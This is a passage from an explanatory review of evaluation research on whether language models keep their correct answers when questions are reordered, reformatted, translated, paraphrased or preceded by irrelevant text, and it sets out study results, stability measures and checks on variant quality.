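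It is unclear how much of this loss is due to order. Cavalin and colleagues repeated the MedQA analysis with only the ten variants that kept all five options. Strict accuracy on those ten, calculated here from their published Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy scores, was about 76% for GPT-4o and 24% for MedLlama3, compared with 73% and 18% on all 26. Most of the loss therefore remains without the variants that change the number of options. But eight of the ten contain "none of the above", and only one changes nothing except the order of the options.

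*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on about 3,150 medical questions, each in seven formats. Besides the original, one format moved the correct option to D, one removed the option labels, and one used Roman numerals as labels. Another asked for the three incorrect options, and another replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options". The last removed the options and asked for a free-form answer. A strict score counted a question as correct only if the model responded correctly in all seven formats.

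| Model | Mean accuracy over formats | Accuracy in the "none" format | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 64.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 63.5% | 54.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0% | 55.2% | 45.6% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 58.0% | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

Strict accuracy cannot exceed accuracy in the hardest format, which was the "none" format for every model in the table. GPT-5-mini scored between 81% and 91% in the other six formats, so the "none" format accounts for much of its low strict score. When a model changed its answer in only one format, that format was usually the "none" version, the request for incorrect options or the free-form question. The strict scores therefore show that medical answers are sensitive to the format of the question, but they provide little evidence about the effect of option order. Some failures may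 also be due to chance, because each model answered each version only once and the reasoning models used their default sampling settings.

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training does not make models more robust. Two of their three comparisons support this. MedGemma-4B had a strict accuracy of 3.3%, against 6.3% for the general-purpose Gemma-3-4B, and MediPhi-3.8B also did worse than its counterpart. But Llama3-Med42-8B did better than Llama-3-8B, with 12.9% against 8.9%.

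They also showed the three strongest models only the options, without the questions. Accuracy was typically 40% to 50%, well above the 25% expected from chance, while strict accuracy was below 10%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the models relied on fragile shortcuts. Part of the drop was inevitable, because a model cannot recognise a correct option that the "none" format removes.

### When the examples give away the position

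A model can pass a permutation test without any knowledge if the solved examples in the prompt reveal where the answer is. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) demonstrated this in *ABCD* with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions. Each question and its four options are made of random words, and the "correct" answer is chosen at random. Without clues from the examples, a model can do no better than 25%.

Nowak and colleagues tested 13 models with a prompt that contained five solved examples. They moved the correct answer to A in both the examples and the test question, then to B, and so on. Every model averaged at least 40%, and some scored above 95%. When the correct answers were in their original, random positions, all of the models scored around 25%.

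A fixed preference for one position could not produce these results. A model that always chose C would score 100% when the correct answers were at C and 0% in the other three arrangements, averaging 25%. The models must have been using the examples. GPT-OSS referred to the example questions' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B did not mention them but still consistently scored above 50%.

A model that copied the answer position from the examples would get perfect strict accuracy and perfect consistency over these arrangements. A rotation test should therefore keep the examples fixed, or at least mix the positions of their correct answers, while it rotates the options of the test question. Nowak and colleagues kept the examples fixed in their GPQA test. On their other benchmarks, the examples' correct answers moved together with the test answer, so the changes in accuracy there combine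 the effects of option order and of the examples.

Their remedy is to replace the letters with identical dashes and have the model write out its chosen option in full. A second program then matches that text to the closest option. On NonsenseQA this brought eight of the 13 models down to an average of about 25%. On five real benchmarks it reduced the variance of accuracy across arrangements to about a third on average. However, the average variance barely fell on MMLU-Pro, and Qwen3-14B's variance nearly tripled or more on three of the five benchmarks.

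### The order of the prompt examples

NonsenseQA changes the balance of answers among the examples in a few-shot prompt. The choice of examples and their order can also vary. All three can affect the answer because the model computes each next token from the whole prompt, including the examples' labels. Nowak and colleagues credit Zhao and colleagues' *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) with exploring majority bias, a tendency to give the most common label among the examples, and recency bias, a tendency to give the labels nearest the end of the prompt.

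Suppose a prompt shows two positive and two negative film reviews and asks the model to classify a fifth. If the negative examples come last, recency bias pushes the answer towards "negative". Replacing one negative example with a third positive one adds a majority bias towards "positive". A small push can reverse the answer if the model would otherwise give "positive" a probability of 55%, but probably not if that probability would be 95%.

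The best-known early studies measured how the order of the examples affects average accuracy. Zhao and colleagues changed only this order and saw GPT-3's accuracy vary by tens of percentage points, according to *Order Matters* (2025). Lu and colleagues, in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts* (2021), found that some orders brought models close to the best results of the time, while others left them near chance. Their tasks included classifying film reviews and news articles.

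The difference between these averages is the minimum share of items whose answers changed. If one order gives 90% accuracy and another gives 50%, which is chance when the only labels are "positive" and "negative", at least 40% of the items must have switched between right and wrong.

More recent work rarely measures changes in individual answers directly. *Order Matters* compares the effect of example order with the effect of example choice, but it measures the spread of scores. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) does report the fraction of questions whose answers change, but it moves the whole block of examples to a different place in the prompt instead of reordering them. Neither measure shows how many correct answers a current model would lose if the same examples appeared in another order.

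There is better evidence that the examples as a whole still influence models trained to follow instructions. Most of the models in the NonsenseQA test had such training, and all of them were affected when the correct answers to the examples shared a position. But five examples with the same correct letter are an extreme case, and reordering them would not change that letter. The test therefore shows that the balance of answers still matters, but not how much order matters when the answers are mixed.

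Strict scores from the other tests don't fill this gap. Neither Nalbandyan and colleagues nor Cocchieri and colleagues used examples in their prompts. Cavalin and colleagues used five examples for MMLU and 25 for ARC-Challenge, but varied only the options.

A direct test would keep the question, its options and the set of examples fixed, change only the order of the examples, and record whether each originally correct answer stays correct. Five examples can appear in 120 orders, so testing them all would require five times as many runs as testing all 24 orders of four options. Varying the choice of examples as well makes a complete test impractical, because there are about 75 million ways to choose five examples from a pool of 100.

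## Do correct answers survive translation into another language?

Many correct answers do not survive translation. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts that are well documented in only one of twelve languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro kept about two-thirds of its correct answers when the questions were asked in another language. Such losses are harder to interpret than losses from reordering answer options, because translation changes every word of a question and also tests how well the model reads the second language.

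### Accuracy in each language and agreement between languages

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly in English and 60% in Japanese. It gets only 20% wrong in English, so at least 40% of the questions must be among those it answers correctly in both languages. The share can't exceed 60%, its accuracy in Japanese. In general, if the two accuracies are *a* and *b*, the share answered correctly in both languages lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

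| Measure | Least overlap | Unrelated errors | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Right in at least one | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Right in both, as a share of those right in either | 40% | 52% | 75% |
| Right in Japanese, given right in English | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Right in English, given right in Japanese | 67% | 80% | 100% |

The last two rows depend on which language is the original. If English is the original and Japanese is the only variant, the chance of a correct Japanese answer given a correct English one is 1 minus the any-flip rate.

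A model's strict accuracy can be no higher than its accuracy in its weakest language, just as it could be no higher than its accuracy on the hardest format in the medical tests. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), twelve models averaged 53% in Italian and 16% in Swahili, so their average strict accuracy over the benchmark's nine languages could be at most 16%.

Researchers also measure whether a model gives the same answer in two languages, right or wrong. This consistency tends to rise with accuracy, because two correct answers always agree. To separate the two, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, sort pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. They take the rate of agreement in each group under an old method and calculate how much agreement a new method would produce if only the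 sizes of the groups changed. Asking models to work through several languages raised agreement six points above that level, so better accuracy was not the only reason for the increase.

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed RankC, which compares whole rankings of candidate answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sets out the calculation:

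1. Rank the same *M* candidate answers by their probability in each language.
2. For every *j* from 1 to *M*, find the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common.
3. Give each share a weight proportional to e^(*M* − *j*), so that the top of the ranking counts most, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Add up the weighted shares.

With three candidates, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a model ranks the candidates for the capital of France as Paris, Lyon, Rome in English and Lyon, Paris, Rome in Japanese, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, and RankC is 0.33. If it ranks Lyon first and Paris second in both languages, RankC is 1, although both answers are wrong. RankC therefore does not measure whether a correct answer survives translation. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes RankC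 as a Spearman rank correlation, which is a different calculation.

### How many answers models lose

Goldman and colleagues looked for Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of their twelve languages. For instance, the voice actor Tobias Meister has an article only in German, so German is the source language for a question about who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 such questions with the help of a language model, translated each into the other eleven languages, and had people check the results. Their "overall" score is the share of versions answered correctly in both the source and the target language. Their "transfer" score is the same share among only the questions that the model answered correctly in the source language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language.

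| Model | Right in source language | Right in both | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

The averages apparently include the source-language version itself, which always counts as kept. Without it, Gemini 2.0 Pro's share would be about 62%.

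Later models do better on the benchmark. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, report 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.9% for GPT-5. They call this a transfer score, but their formula measures the share of questions answered correctly in both languages. The rise could therefore mean that the newer models know more of the facts, keep more of their correct answers when the language changes, or both.

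In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) took four-option questions from local exams and other native sources in 91 languages and translated them into English. They separated questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics, from questions about local knowledge that is rarely documented in English, such as folk practices.

| Model | Same answer everywhere: original | English | Local knowledge: original | English |
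|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 35.4% |

The three leading models do better in the original language, especially on local knowledge, while the small Llama model does better in English.

Romanou and colleagues also report that models lose correct answers when questions about particular regions are asked in the original language instead of English. The losses range from 9.3% to 57.5% across models. These figures appear to be percentages of the questions answered correctly in English, because no model's accuracies would allow it to lose 57.5% of all questions. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses among the four options.

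*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss. Eight open models judged whether 1,500 claims were true or false in eight languages. On average, the models misjudged 15.7% of the claims they had judged correctly in English when given the same claims in another language.

A drop in average score shows only the minimum share of questions that a model answers correctly in one language but not in another. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored about seven points lower outside English on the same trivia questions, so it lost correct answers on at least about 7% of them. Training can improve accuracy without making answers more consistent across languages. In *PolyFact* (2026), von Rad, Arts and colleagues trained models on parallel questions in twelve languages, and the method that gave the highest accuracy on similar questions did not give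 the highest consistency.

### Why a fact may be out of reach in another language

One proposed cause is that a model learns a fact in only one language. To test this, Oji and colleagues continued training a small English model on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, the model then chose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones.

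| Persian training text | Right in English | Right in Persian | Right in both | Both, as a share of either | Persian right, given English right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 23% | 27.5% |
| Complete | 52.6% | 46.6% | 31.4% | 46% | 59.7% |
| Subjects removed | 51.6% | 32.4% | 20.6% | 32% | 39.9% |
| Unrelated sentences removed | 54.2% | 47.2% | 33.4% | 49% | 61.6% |

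Removing the subjects cut Persian accuracy by 14 points, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not reduce it. Much of the agreement between the two languages therefore came from learning the same fact twice. Some knowledge still transferred between the languages, since the remaining accuracy of 39.9% is well above the 27.5% of a model with no Persian training. This is strong causal evidence, but only for one pair of languages and for models with 572 million parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones.

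Larger models can also fail to recall a fact in a language that documents it. Diskind and colleagues used facts that Wikipedia covers in every language they tested. Accuracy on direct questions in Japanese was 39.3%, rising to 52.6% when the model reasoned in Japanese and to 70.6% when it chose the language of its reasoning. More attempts do not explain this advantage, since thirteen attempts in Japanese produced at least one right answer for 68.5% of questions, while one attempt through each of thirteen languages did so for 86.2%.

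A second proposed cause is that the model has the information internally but fails to turn it into a correct answer in the target language. According to Piratla and colleagues, earlier work by Mingyang Wang and colleagues argued that models often find an answer in English internally and then make errors when translating it.

Ahmad and colleagues found evidence of a related failure. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They scored the probe and the model's own verdicts by how often each ranked a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Arabic claims, Llama-3B's verdicts scored 0.523, but the probe scored 0.871.

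A probe can pick up information the model never uses, so this alone would not show that the last step failed. However, Ahmad and colleagues also shifted and rotated each language's activations to line up with the English ones. This raised Llama-3B's Arabic score to 0.841 without changing its weights, and reduced the average loss of correct English verdicts over all models from 15.7% to 12.3%. They attribute slightly less than half of the original gap between English and the other languages to this read-out failure and the rest to weaker internal information. Their models only had to answer "true" or "false", so the test does not cover errors in translating a name.

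The third proposed cause is a difference in script, which mainly concerns names. Qi and colleagues found that consistency between two languages depended more on shared vocabulary than on how closely the languages were related. Goldman and colleagues later found that models transferred facts more easily between languages with the same script, including from European languages to Indonesian, which is unrelated but also uses the Latin alphabet.

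Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, adjusted for how well each model reads each language and found that a shared script still raised accuracy by 12 to 13 points, while a shared language family made no detectable difference. When they began the model's reasoning with the key name in its original script, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others.

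Piratla and colleagues found a much larger effect with Gemini 2.0 models. Putting the original names into the translated questions recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy. Part of this gain may come from a hint, because a name in Hindi script also indicates where the fact comes from. Goldman and colleagues had raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall score from 34.5% to 41.4% just by naming the source language.

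Finally, a model may be able to recall a fact in both languages but less reliably in one. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It answered correctly in Hindi (1992), but its answers in other languages were scattered around that year. Combining ten sampled answers per language narrowed the gap between languages, and there was almost no gap on questions the model answered very consistently in the source language. A single wrong answer in the second language may therefore be due to chance.

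They estimate that at least 90% of questions show no lasting difference between languages once the samples are combined. That figure includes questions on which the languages agreed from the start, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap is due to chance.

### False flips and how to detect them

A bad translation can turn a correct answer into an apparent failure. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from machine-translated benchmarks. A Danish translation replaces a shorter stopping distance with a shorter stopping time, and a Slovenian one changes feet to metres without converting the numbers. Among questions that models solved in English, accuracy was 6 to 11 points lower when the translation contained errors. That estimate relies on language models to find the errors, and even the best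 of them agreed only moderately with professional translators.

One mistranslated number can change the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found translation errors in MGSM, a standard multilingual mathematics benchmark, that distorted the accuracy gaps between languages. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* found several defects simply by comparing the numbers in nine translations. One defect explained why all twelve models scored zero on one set of questions in Bengali and Chinese.

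Machine translation does not always lower scores. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested two models in 43 languages and found them no less accurate on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. But equal averages don't rule out false flips on individual questions.

The correct answer to a culture-bound question, such as one about the voting age or a speed limit, may depend on the country, and translation can remove the clue to which country is meant. A model that answers for Britain when asked in English and for Spain when asked in Spanish may be right both times. Naming the country in every version prevents this ambiguity. Other checks that variants are equivalent apply to both translations and paraphrases.

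The model may not understand the question even when the translation is perfect. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on comprehension alone, and humans outperformed them in nearly every language.

As a control, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant passage in the source language and asked the question in the target language. Its overall score rose from 34.5% to 94.3%, so it understood nearly all of the questions well enough to find the answer in a text. Most of its failures must therefore have come from recall. The control gives the model extra help, though, because the passage also supplies the key names in their original script.

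Romanou and colleagues instead used questions with the same answer everywhere as a baseline for general language difficulty. After they subtracted the losses on those questions from the losses on regional ones, at most 5.8 points remained for any model. Most of the regional losses in that direction, from English to the original language, could therefore reflect weak command of the language. This comparison works for averages but cannot explain why a model lost a particular answer. For that, a researcher has to test the item itself:

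| Check on a lost answer | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A bilingual reader compares the two versions | They ask different things | Translation error or missing context |
| Sample both versions many times | The correct answer is the most frequent in both | Chance |
| Add a passage that contains the answer, written in the second language | The model still answers wrongly | Weak command of the language |
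| Put the key name in its original script | The model now answers correctly | Failure to recognise the name, or a hint about the source |
| All four | The versions match and the model understands the question, but it still rarely gives the correct answer without the passage | Weak recall of the fact in that language |

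## Do larger models and step-by-step reasoning remove the fragility?

Larger models and step-by-step reasoning usually make correct answers more stable, but neither removes the fragility. Reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer, as in arithmetic. There is little evidence that it stabilises the recall of obscure facts.

### Six sizes of the same model

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. Faghih and colleagues gave their paraphrased questions to six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in both modes. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA. The "kept" columns, calculated from their figures, are strict accuracy divided by headline accuracy.

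| Model size | Direct: headline | Direct: strict | Kept | Reasoning: headline | Reasoning: strict | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.4% | 8.5% | 42% | 21.3% | 8.9% | 42% |
| 1.7B | 16.9% | 7.0% | 41% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 64% |
| 4B | 35.7% | 16.9% | 47% | 67.5% | 48.3% | 72% |
| 8B | 47.4% | 31.9% | 67% | 72.9% | 61.5% | 84% |
| 14B | 62.6% | 41.2% | 66% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 85% |
| 32B | 65.2% | 44.1% | 68% | 81.8% | 69.8% | 85% |

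Above 8 billion parameters, larger models answer more questions correctly, but about the same share of their correct answers is stable. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help the smallest model. It raises the largest model's strict accuracy from 44.1% to 69.8%, but about 15% of that model's correct answers are still fragile.

The 32B model's gain from reasoning may be smaller, because its results cover 388 questions without reasoning and only 275 with it. It got every paraphrase right on about 171 questions without reasoning and 192 with it. If it would have failed most of the questions missing from the reasoning results, reasoning added far fewer stable answers than the percentages suggest.

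Much of the gain also comes with higher headline accuracy. Qwen3-4B with reasoning has about the same headline accuracy (67.5%) as Qwen3-32B without it (65.2%), and its strict accuracy is only four points higher.

On mathematics, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning depends on the benchmark. Among the MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B first got right, reasoning reduced the share with conflicting results across paraphrases from 16.3% to 4.3%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the share fell only from 28.0% to 25.1%.

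On SimpleQA, reasoning did not improve Qwen3-32B's results. Its strict accuracy went from 1.6% to 0.8%, and the share of questions originally answered correctly that had conflicting labels rose from 62.8% to 68.8%. Because there were only 43 correct answers without reasoning and 32 with it, these results don't show that reasoning made the model worse. Across the five larger sizes combined, 103 of 152 correct answers (68%) had conflicting labels without reasoning and 63 of 103 (61%) did with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

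### Meaningless text before the question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put irrelevant text before the questions without rewording them, so there was no risk of a paraphrase changing their meaning.

The text consisted of made-up words such as "grfogdm", built from random letters. The experiment used ten such texts of about 10,000 tokens each and up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, a checked version of SimpleQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Each model answered every question 20 times without a text and 20 times with one, using each of the ten texts twice. The answers were sampled randomly, so the repeated runs give an estimate of the model's chance of answering each question correctly.

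For each question, they calculated how much this chance changed when the text was added, and then summarised the changes in two ways:

- Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring whether it was a gain or a loss.
- Worst-tail Degradation is the average loss on the 10% of questions that suffered most.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Its chance of success falls from 90% to 40% on one, rises from 30% to 80% on another, and stays the same on the other eight. Average accuracy does not change, but Instability is (50 + 50)/10 = 10% and Worst-tail Degradation is 50%. Random sampling alone would make both measures positive, so each subtracts an estimate of that effect.

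The table gives each model's largest value across the four benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used their lowest reasoning setting, and the others did not reason before answering.

| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Highest Instability | Highest Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 points | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 points | 3.6% | 15.3% |
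| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 points | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 points | 6.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 points | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 points | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 points | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 points | 11.3% | 53.2% |

Mistral Large 3's average accuracy on GPQA fell by only 3.0 points, but its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that did not reason.

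An instability of 5% could mean that every question moved by five points or that a few moved a lot, so it is not a flip rate. The results are closer to the second case, since the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. The measure may also miss some changes because it averages over the ten texts first, so if one text helps on a question and another hurts equally, the two effects cancel out.

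GPT-5.4 was also unstable when the added text consisted of ordinary web pages or earlier questions and answers, which are more natural tests than made-up words. The different types of text affected partly overlapping sets of questions. Ten tokens were enough to have an effect, but length also mattered. GPT-5.4's Worst-tail Degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. For both models, the questions affected by the longest texts were mostly different from those affected by the shortest.

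### Different models lose different answers

Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that some questions are fragile for every model, as might happen if the questions were badly worded. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes on the same questions was 0.00. Two models' lists of their 50 most degraded questions share about eight questions on average, compared with five for random lists.

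Noise does not explain the lack of overlap. When one model's answers were randomly split into two halves, the changes in the two halves were strongly correlated (0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro). Questions that three language models judged ambiguous were no more likely to change than those judged clear.

A model's own uncertainty was a better predictor of which results would change. GPT-5.4's results tended to change more on questions it answered correctly only some of the time, though the correlation was modest (0.21) and this inconsistency did not predict whether the change would be a gain or a loss. This fits the earlier finding that reordering options mostly changes answers that were nearly tied. Fragile questions found with one model are of little use for predicting which correct answers another model will lose.

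### What reasoning repairs

For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, switching from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Low effort added only about 130 tokens of reasoning per question. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce Worst-tail Degradation further for either model.

The older GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning mode, so it was asked to think step by step in its reply. Each cell in the table gives the figure for a brief answer, then the figure for a step-by-step one.

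| Benchmark | Accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% → 81.2% | 4.3% → 1.3% | 19.7% → 6.4% |
| GPQA | 57.3% → 64.1% | 5.6% → 2.3% | 22.7% → 3.7% |
| SimpleQA | 30.4% → 32.2% | 3.1% → 1.7% | 11.8% → 7.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8% → 4.6% | 1.0% → 0.8% | 5.4% → 4.8% |

On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose by only three points while Worst-tail Degradation fell by two-thirds, so stability improved much more than the accuracy gain alone would explain.

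The benefit may vary because the added text causes different kinds of error on different benchmarks. For GPT-5.4, 62% of the errors it introduced on MMLU-Pro were calculation slips, while 96% of those on SimpleQA were wrong facts. High reasoning effort nearly eliminated the slips on MMLU-Pro, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes misread the problem or applied the wrong rule. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but if it can't reliably recall a fact, such as which team came second in a football group, extra steps give it little to check its answer against.

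In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without the added text, it first chose the option 19, then worked out that the answer was 20 and corrected itself. With the text, it again chose 19 but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Both times, it chose an option before doing the calculation, which reasoning first would avoid.

Step-by-step reasoning does not always make answers more stable. Hanna and Feng found that Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers after the options were reordered almost as often when it reasoned first as when it did not. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but typos made by swapping letters lowered it to 70%. At least 20 of the 90 correct answers (22%) were therefore fragile.

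### When better models are less stable

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in stability. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reach 81.2% and 80.2% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but their Worst-tail Degradation is 26.2% and 10.0%. Something other than accuracy must have made the newer model more stable.

Training can also increase fragility. Zhang and colleagues compared small open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 72.5% to 73.8%, while its Worst-tail Degradation rose from 13.7% to 21.3%. For Gemma-4-12B, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5% and Worst-tail Degradation from 24.5% to 40.7%.

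Larger models are not always more stable either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language reward models, which score how well a recorded attempt carries out an instruction. Within the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to be more sensitive to the wording of the instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

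For agents, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that robustness generally improves with size, but smaller models are often at least as consistent between runs as larger ones. Some of this consistency may come from repeated failure, since a model that fails a task every time gets full marks on the outcome score described earlier.

### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark can make a model look stable because it is too easy or too hard. A very accurate model has little room to flip, as the flip cap showed, and very low accuracy also limits Instability and Worst-tail Degradation. If average accuracy is *A* both with and without the added text, the losses and gains, averaged over all questions, are equal. The losses cannot exceed *A* and the gains cannot exceed 1 − *A*, so neither can exceed the smaller of these two values. Instability is therefore at most twice that smaller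 value. Worst-tail Degradation is at most ten times that value, because all the losses could fall on one tenth of the questions, and it can never exceed 100%.

| Average accuracy | Highest possible Instability | Highest possible Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 7.6% | 38% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 78% | 44% | 100% |
| 99% | 2% | 10% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam is only 3.8%, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its low Instability there, 1.0%, may be a floor effect. Its Instability on MMLU-Pro, an easier benchmark, is 4.3%. Relative to the highest values possible at its accuracy on each benchmark, its Instability is about 13% on Humanity's Last Exam and 10% on MMLU-Pro.

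In Faghih and colleagues' results, Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning answered none of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, so it had no correct answers to lose and its reported majority-flip rate is 0%. Its labels also appeared stable across paraphrases because it declined to answer almost everything. On average, its most frequent label covered 97.0% of a question's paraphrases, compared with 89.8% for GPT-4.1.

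A model with 99% accuracy would look at least as stable as GPT-5.5 does on MMLU-Pro, however its errors were distributed. This limit on flips depends on accuracy over the variants, so a perfect score on the original questions does not rule them out. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered all 141 original problems from MATH-500 correctly, but its strict accuracy was 93.6%, nine problems fewer. Six of the nine had conflicting results across paraphrases, and the other three apparently failed on every paraphrase. The 4B, 8B and 14B models with reasoning also lost three problems each by majority vote, so a few faulty paraphrases may be responsible.

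Harder problems can reveal instability that doesn't appear on easier ones. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on pairs of equivalent logic problems about which things are in front of or behind others. With medium or high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 steps. At 2,048 steps, in a test that also changed how the problems were presented, it scored 94% on the original versions and 65% on the equivalent ones with high effort. So at least 31% of the problems it solved in their original form, it got wrong in the equivalent form.

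### The newest models

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon came out between 3 September and 13 October 2026, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). No published test appears to measure how many of their correct answers stay correct after rewording, reordering or translation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, uses "robustness" in a different sense. Its robustness tests cover jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. One jailbreak test resembles strict accuracy in that the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI tested for factual errors using conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison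 does not show whether its correct answers would stay correct if the questions were reworded.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with misleading messages during a conversation, which change the information a model receives and not just its form. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it presented the same 48 cases in five ways. Claude Sonnet 5 found the solution that satisfied the most constraints in 92% of the cases when they were stated formally, but in only 69% when they were stated in neutral biological terms, so it lost at least a quarter of its correct answers when the framing changed.

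## Are the variants really the same question?

When a model gets a variant wrong, the variant may be at fault. In one problem from MathCheck, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, Grace weighs 125 and Alex weighs 2 less than four times as much, or 498. GPT-4 Turbo's paraphrase gives Alex's weight as "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace". Thomas and Thomas, who audited MathCheck as part of *FormInv*, read this as 2 × (2 × (2 × 125)) − 2, or 998. A model that reads it the same way is marked wrong even though it made no mistake.

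### How researchers write and check variants

Language models write most paraphrases, and they rarely refuse. Of the 53,966 questions Lunardi and colleagues started with, the model declined to paraphrase only 31. Checking that the paraphrases keep the original meaning is harder, and every method can miss errors.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Discards paraphrases that share too many words with the original | Any change of meaning |
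| Embedding similarity | Converts both texts to lists of numbers and measures how close they are | Small changes that alter the logic, such as "if" to "only if" |
| Model as judge | Asks a language model whether both texts ask the same thing | Misreadings that the judge shares with the writer |
| Entailment in both directions | Tests whether each text implies the other | Errors by the model that runs the test |
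| Human annotation | Asks people whether both texts ask the same thing | Slips, and faults that only an expert would notice |
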